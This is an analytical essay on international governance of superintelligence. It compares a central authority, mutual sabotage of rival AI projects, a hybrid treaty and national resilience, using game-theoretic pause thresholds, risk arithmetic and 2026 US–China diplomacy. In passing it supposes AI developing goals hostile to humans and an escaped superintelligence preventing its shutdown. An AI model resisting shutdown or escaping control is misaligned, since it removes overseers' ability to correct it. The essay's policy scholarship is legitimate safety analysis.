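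If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still suffers from any accident the rival causes. It will then pause only if C is above about 8.9. In general, a state prefers to pause under these conditions:

- if the rival pauses, C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1
- if the rival races, C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty. The formulas give these thresholds:

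| | Both may settle on a pause if C is above | A pause is the only stable outcome if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal rivals** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **More uncertainty (0.2)** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7)** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **One rival ahead, with a 90% chance of winning** | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Below the first threshold, equal rivals both race. Between the two thresholds, each does whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. In the last row, the leader would pause even if its rival did not once C is above about 1.0, but the weaker country would keep racing until C reached 3.7, so it is the one that needs persuading.

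This seems to contradict the argument that a strong state has the most to lose from a central authority, but a "pause" in the model doesn't end the contest. One side still wins, with maximum safety, and if both pause, the leader keeps its original odds of winning. A ban with no end date would take away that chance. The model therefore fits a temporary halt for safety research much better than a long prohibition. It also leaves out secret cheating, and its creators expect that a pause would be harder to sustain with more countries.

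Seven researchers argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence includes an open letter of March 2023 with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit later that year, and an executive order by President Biden. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

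In this model, enforcement could also give a state reason to keep to a pause. Suppose rivals or inspectors stopped enough secret projects that breaking the pause raised a state's chance of winning only from 50% to 58%. Racing would then be worth at most 0.58 × 0.85, or about 0.49, compared with 0.50 for keeping to the pause. A government would therefore keep to the pause even if it thought losing control was no worse than losing the race.

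### Consent that mutual sabotage needs after all

A government can threaten sabotage on its own, but it needs its rival's cooperation to keep the rival's projects vulnerable. In Perry World House's collection, Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project. The owner can protect or hide the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals through measures such as openness and shared technology. A government can do the first two by itself, and both undermine MAIM. MAIM depends on reassurance, which works only if the rival believes it.

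The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence worked partly because each side could see the other's radars and launchers. Satellites could similarly check a promise not to put data centres underground. But outsiders could not check a promise to leave data centres open to hackers, because satellites can't see a company fixing its software flaws. Companies also have to fix those flaws to keep criminals out.

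American politics is moving towards greater protection for AI laboratories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An administration that believes this is unlikely to ask those laboratories to remain vulnerable to Chinese hackers.

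The escalation ladder and inspections need agreement too. Without it, states are left with the least stable version of MAIM.

### Could threats of sabotage lead to a treaty?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. In the earlier example, mistaken attacks on permitted projects cut the value of holding back from 30 to 17.5, so inspections that prevented these mistakes would be worth 12.5 to the owner. The owner should accept inspections unless the secrets they revealed would do it more than 12.5 worth of harm.

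The owner of a permitted project has a reason to accept inspections only if a rival might otherwise attack the project by mistake. The owner also has to believe that accepting inspections will end this danger. If it expects sabotage anyway, letting inspectors in only helps the saboteur.

The opposite view is that sabotage destroys the trust a treaty needs. Iran's experience partly supports both sides. The Stuxnet worm did not prevent the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted extensive inspections, although sanctions probably did more than the worm to get Iran to negotiate. After the open bombing of June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors. Covert sabotage may harm later talks less than an open attack does, because the victim can negotiate without seeming to give in.

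Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust between the two countries. Neither government would need to trust the other's intentions, but both would still have to trust the inspectors' evidence and the brakes themselves.

Export controls on chips are a milder form of pressure, and they show how leverage can weaken. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi still gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI.

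The talks had continued despite the pressure, but neither government announced any inspections in return for relief. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as China tried to build its own supply. If China succeeds, an embargo by either a rival or an international authority will be much less effective.

### MIRI's route in stages

Scher and colleagues call their treaty an end goal and propose reaching it in stages. Governments could build the parts of the finished system separately. Police and intelligence agencies would locate existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers, and governments would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centres until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips. More countries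 would join over time.

A government could do much of the work at home to locate its own chips before it signed any agreement. This would help it catch smugglers even if the talks failed.

Complying in stages also reduces what each side risks at any one time. If a state would lose 100 by complying fully while its rival cheated, it might lose only about 10 by complying with the first of ten equal steps, and it could stop there if the rival had not done its part. But the two sides would still have to agree on the order of the steps, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do over the atomic bomb.

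The other difficulty is time, since six stages of six months each would take three years. At the rate of progress the drafters cite, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 in that time, so inspectors would finish their system for finding big clusters just as smaller ones became dangerous. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay makes AI hardware more likely to spread beyond inspectors' reach.

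### What governments had agreed by November 2026

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During the visit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced that the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American announcement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the talks are not specifically about AI vastly better than humans.

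On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

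Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He had previously argued that regulation would help China win, so this was a change, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That rules out a central authority for now, but perhaps not a deal between the two presidents. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

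In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and that Elon Musk agreed with Amodei.

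Trump refused to slow AI development. Instead, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported this in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

Very little of this concerns enforcement between states:

| | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
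|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | Nothing | Nobody | One side can warn or question the other |
| **Understanding on military AI** | Major military action without human involvement | Not announced | Not announced |
| **"Joint guardrails"** | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| **White House accord** | Six companies' own conduct | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
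| **American chip controls** | China's access to advanced chips | The US government | Penalties for exporters |

Only the chip controls are coercive, and they don't enforce a limit on what anyone may build. Since their purpose is to preserve an American lead, China could not get them lifted just by developing AI more carefully. Amodei's evaluators would provide a kind of verification, but they would reassure a foreign government only if it trusted them.

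Pressure to limit AI is growing in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Congress could impose these measures on American companies, but not on China.

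### Chinese views

Chinese leaders and official publications now openly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Xi told Trump that their countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A few days earlier, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the analyst Matt Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on the danger in such an authoritative publication. But the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's own view.

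Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, opposes restricting AI development over such fears. In remarks relayed by sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, he said restrictions should apply only to systems that could go beyond their design limits or change their own goals. An intelligence recursion might well fall under that exception, so his position leaves some room for a narrow red line but very little for the broad halt MIRI wants.

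Other officials worry about security at home. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's main intelligence agency, has warned that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) summarises an article by Fu Xiaoqiang, president of a think tank linked to the Chinese intelligence services. Fu wants stronger central Party leadership over national security, faster legislation and a national network that uses AI to detect threats. He also accuses unnamed countries of using their technological superiority to contain their rivals, and wants China to depend less on foreign technology.

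A government with these fears has equally good reasons to control its own AI companies and to keep foreign inspectors and hackers out of them.

Chinese commentators also insist on equality. The Global Times opinion article *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?* recommends starting with specific tasks, such as safety testing and fighting cybercrime, so that each success builds trust. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. China would probably see a limit that froze an American lead as more containment. None of these officials and scholars proposes an international body with the power to punish violators or threatens to sabotage American projects.

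### Countries left out of both

Most countries could not build a superintelligence soon, so they would give up little by promising not to. A ban would also protect them from other countries' mistakes. Their objections would probably be about who runs the system and who gets to use the AI it permits. Under MIRI's draft, everyone may keep using existing models, which favours the countries that already have good ones.

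Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. More than fifty years later, those powers still have their weapons. Governments that remember this will probably want guaranteed access to AI from the start and a vote on when the restrictions end. Scher and colleagues propose offering them security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, and sanctioning those that still refuse to join. Seats on the Executive Council might go to powerful states or to those with particular leverage over AI development. Most countries could not bargain for a seat, but the Netherlands could, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips.

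In Perry World House's collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an even more selective arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. Government contracts and access to profitable markets would give companies reasons to join. A cartel would need far fewer participants than a treaty, but its rules would affect many countries that had no part in writing them. It also would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

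Some countries are already in this position. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Trump has also said he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. China is courting such countries with open-source AI, which gives them another supplier and a reason to resist a halt led by Washington.

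Mutual sabotage would offer states like Malaysia even less than an international authority would, since it has no council to join and no benefits to share. If a Malaysian data centre rented chips to a Chinese company for a project that alarmed Washington, the data centre could become a target. Malaysia could not credibly threaten to retaliate, and it has no seat in the dialogue where Washington and Beijing might settle the matter.

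## The three arrangements tested on the same four cases

A central authority, mutual sabotage and a hybrid each look best in the situation their supporters have in mind, so comparing all three on the same cases is fairer. Suppose a system becomes dangerous only if it is trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. By the figures MIRI's treaty drafters use, a hidden cluster of 10,000 top AI chips would need about four months to train such a system.

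The authority here works as Baruch wanted. Its members vote by majority, without vetoes, and lend it their customs officers, hackers and soldiers. Mutual sabotage here means a standoff without agreed inspections, because adding inspectors would bring it close to a hybrid. The hybrid is MIRI's draft treaty, with the United States and China as the only members of its council.

| Case | Central authority | Mutual sabotage | Hybrid |
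|---|---|---|---|
| **A great power's secret project** | A ruling that may come too late | Quick sabotage, then delay or escalation | A blocked inspection, then sabotage |
| **A small state with enough chips** | An embargo, then force | Sabotage, unless a great power protects the state | An embargo or strike backed by both council members |
| **A lawful data centre under suspicion** | Inspectors clear it after a pause | A real chance of attack | Inspectors clear it, if the accuser waits |
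| **The enforcer builds the system** | Members have to improvise | Weaker rivals probably fail to stop it | Each council member can sabotage the other, but hardly anyone can stop both |

### A great power's secret project

Spies would probably notice a hidden project first under all three arrangements, because inspectors need somebody to tell them where to look.

A central authority would then have to make a finding, hold a vote, set a deadline and carry out an operation. If these steps took four months, as in the earlier example, the authority wouldn't act until the day the training run finished, even if spies had found the project on its first day. An embargo would be quicker to order but wouldn't affect the chips the violator already had, so the members would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

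James Fearon's chapter in Perry World House's collection compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction rather than a wrestling match. Each side "bids" by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more. A rival that fears for its survival might accept as much risk as the project's owner. A distant member of the authority probably wouldn't, unless it believed that a loss of control would affect it too.

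Mutual sabotage therefore does best here. One frightened government decides alone and can attack within days, although the owner may start again or retaliate.

The hybrid has much the same result. The accused state blocks the inspection, and its rival resorts to sabotage about a week later than it otherwise would. A week's delay matters little in a four-month run, but the owner could use the warning to copy its files or move the work.

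### A small state with enough chips

Suppose a small country that has signed no agreement buys 10,000 chips through intermediaries. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the collection, points out that outsiders can already struggle to tell who controls a data centre, because one country may operate it on another's territory. They might not know whether the small country controlled the chips or a great power was using it as cover.

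An authority that tracked chips from the factory would notice that some were missing. Its members could cut off further supplies and demand that the state shut the site down, and the state would have no veto. If the state refused, members could destroy the data centre with less fear of a major war. The hybrid would work the same way if Washington and Beijing agreed. Scher and colleagues say they made the use of force explicit in their treaty partly to deter even leaders who wrongly think a superintelligence would benefit them. The near certainty of losing their data centre might stop such leaders even though they would ignore warnings about losing control.

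Under mutual sabotage, American or Chinese intelligence would have to spot the chips, and either government could attack without asking the other. The attack would probably work, but attacking an ally of the other great power could start the kind of crisis that the threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent.

A small state with nuclear weapons would be difficult to constrain under any of the three arrangements. North Korea's population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, yet Fearon argues that its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and that America, despite its far larger forces, has not been able to coerce the regime into stopping its nuclear programme. Losing a data centre would threaten the regime less than an invasion would, so it might not risk a nuclear war over one, but outsiders would have to guess whether it would.

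This case would also become more common. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI's drafters cite, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 370 in three years. A joint strike that is manageable against one state would be much harder to repeat against twenty.

### A lawful data centre under suspicion

Intelligence agencies would probably suspect many innocent sites, because guilty ones would be rare. Under a central authority, inspectors could visit a suspected site before anyone voted on punishment, and an innocent owner would mainly lose the business it missed during the pause.

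Brundage suggests that an owner could show its innocence by accounting for how it used its chips, which can perform only so many operations a second, and leaving only a small amount of unexplained "dark compute". If a data centre with 10,000 chips accounts for 98% of its capacity, the other 2% is equivalent to 200 chips running all the time. Those would take about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could reasonably clear the site. But 50 such data centres would together have the equivalent of 10,000 unexplained chips, enough for a dangerous run in four months if their owner could link them. So inspectors would have to add up the unexplained capacity across a whole country.

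Under mutual sabotage, the government that suspects the site also decides whether it broke the limits, and may have to act before it can be sure. If that government ruins a lawful training run, the owner has nowhere to appeal and may blame the wrong country.

The hybrid protects an innocent site if the host lets inspectors in and the accuser waits for their findings. A small country couldn't block the inspection, so inspectors would probably clear its lawful data centre within days. But the American government could block an inspection of a military site to protect unrelated secrets, and the site would stay under suspicion. The veto could therefore leave innocent data centres in the two most powerful countries with less protection than those elsewhere.

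### The enforcer builds the system

If a central authority's staff were training a forbidden model, its own auditors or a member state's spies might notice. The authority would officially judge its own violation, so its members would have to organise sabotage to stop it. They might have neglected their sabotage capabilities for years, and they would already have told the authority where their chips were. Cheating would be harder for an authority that had only inspectors and no AI projects of its own, because it would first have to take over a large data centre, which the host country would notice.

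Under mutual sabotage, the state most likely to break the limits is the one most capable of sabotage, which probably also has the best defences. Its rivals' intelligence services would have to notice its project, and each government would decide whether to attack. Meanwhile, the offender could disable its rivals' projects and finish its own. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, or lose control of its AI system.

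In the hybrid, a secret American project repeats the first case. A joint project by the United States and China would be worse, because no other country would have a vote on inspections. Other governments could object or try sabotage, but they would be weaker than the two countries they were trying to stop.

Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence, but argues that if AI did confer godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them. This is a good reason not to let an enforcer run advanced AI, but it applies equally to a national project.

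### Thirty years of small risks

Each of these cases describes a single crisis, but a limit might have to last a long time. Barnett and Scher think the world might need decades of research before it could safely end a halt.

In the earlier example, a central authority with a 1% chance each year of being captured by a government or faction had a 26% chance of being captured within 30 years. If mutual sabotage has a 2% chance each year of starting a major war, the chance of such a war within 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%.

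The authority looks safer on these numbers. But if better communication cut the yearly risk of a sabotage war to 0.5%, the 30-year risk would fall to 14% and sabotage would look safer. Nobody has measured either rate, since neither arrangement has a track record.

Thirty years without a sabotage war would be only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. The chance of such a period would be 55% if the true risk were 2% a year and 86% if it were 0.5%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still, after those 30 years, put the chance that the higher one was correct at 39%.

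As long as the yearly rates stay constant, the length of time can't change which arrangement looks safer, because the one with the lower rate is ahead from the first year. It can if an authority is especially dangerous to set up. Suppose there is a one-off 10% chance that creating it leads to disaster, perhaps because a state attacks rather than give up its lead:

| | Central authority fails | Sabotage leads to war |
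|---|---|---|
| **Starting case, 30 years** | 26% | 45% |
| **Lower risk of sabotage war, 30 years** | 26% | 14% |
| **One-off risk of 10%, 5 years** | 14% | 10% |
| **One-off risk of 10%, 30 years** | 33% | 45% |

With the one-off risk, sabotage looks safer for about the first ten years and the authority looks safer after that. Supporters of the two approaches may therefore disagree less than they seem. Hendrycks and Khoja want to hold off superintelligence for some years, while Barnett and Scher are planning for a halt that could last a generation.

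A hybrid can fail through either capture or war. If the yearly risk is 0.3% for capture and 1% for war, the chance of at least one failure in 30 years is 32%. But if the inspectors don't make war less likely and its yearly risk stays at 2%, the chance rises to 50%, which is worse than under sabotage alone. A hybrid is safer than sabotage alone only if its inspectors reduce the risk of war by more than the risk of capture they add.

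None of these figures include the chance that someone builds the forbidden system anyway, which is the failure the limit exists to prevent. Suppose that chance is 3% a year under mutual sabotage and 1% under a central authority. Combined with the earlier risks, the chance of at least one disaster in 30 years is then 78% with sabotage and 45% with the authority. If the authority acts so slowly that its yearly chance of this failure is 5%, its total rises to 84%. A small difference in how well each arrangement stops projects could therefore matter more than everything else in the calculation.

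### What can be undone

Capture and war also differ in how permanent they are. The members of a captured authority might regain control of it if they had kept their own armies. A war that stopped after a few attacks on data centres would be terrible, but the countries involved could rebuild. A nuclear war or a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might do permanent damage.

Suppose one sabotage war in ten becomes nuclear, and members fail to recover a captured authority one time in ten. In the starting case, the 30-year risk of irreversible disaster is then about 6% under sabotage and 3% under the authority. If members instead fail half the time, the authority's risk rises to 14%, above the risk under sabotage, even though the chance of capture is the same.

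Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may choose, and that leaders should weigh their own citizens' interests against other people's only within that limit. A government that accepted at most a 5% risk of irreversible disaster would reject sabotage and accept the authority on the first set of numbers, but reject both on the second. It would then have to compare them with the race, which might exceed the 5% limit by more.

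A loss of control could be the least reversible failure, because neither a reformed authority nor a peace settlement would help much if an escaped superintelligence could stop people from switching it off.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to "ride out" the arrival of AGI without relying on an international authority or sabotage. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid a strategic disaster and keep as many options open as possible, whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

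According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blogger's review, the paper rejects MAIM's attacks on AI infrastructure because they could escalate catastrophically. It also doubts that states could reliably tell when a rival was close to AGI, but proposes a new intelligence centre to watch for destabilising uses of AI. The reviewer calls this a contradiction, but it may not be one, since an army has to build, test and practise with a new weapon, which is often easier to see than progress inside a laboratory.

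Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

In Perry World House's collection, Mueller notes that most of the defensive measures behind resilience are in place before a crisis, so they don't depend on a rival believing a threat or a promise. Most of them also do little to frighten other countries. But a country has to pay for most of them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the country has left unprotected.

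For the wrongly suspected data centre, resilience probably does better than any of the three arrangements, because nobody is trying to shut the site down and an attack would be less likely to succeed. Resilience also creates no enforcer that could abuse its power. But in the other cases, the forbidden project goes ahead.

That may be acceptable if the danger is a hostile country with better weapons, but it leaves a large gap if the danger is loss of control. Suppose a race carries a 15% risk of losing control and a separate 10% risk of war, for a combined risk of about 24%. Removing the risk of war would still leave 15%. Resilience might reduce that 15% somewhat, because a government that thought it could survive coming second would have less reason to cut corners on safety. It would not stop a government or company that was reckless for other reasons.

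Mazarr accepts that AI systems could cause serious harm on their own, and his resilience programme includes work on keeping them under control. He expects a chain of separate incidents, which would give societies time to learn from the early ones. If an intelligence recursion led to superintelligence within months, there might be no early incidents to learn from. Barnett and Scher doubt that defences would keep up even with human misuse of AI, since some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to build than to defend against.

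Resilience could also make later enforcement harder, because spare power supplies, backup sites and strong cybersecurity protect forbidden projects too.
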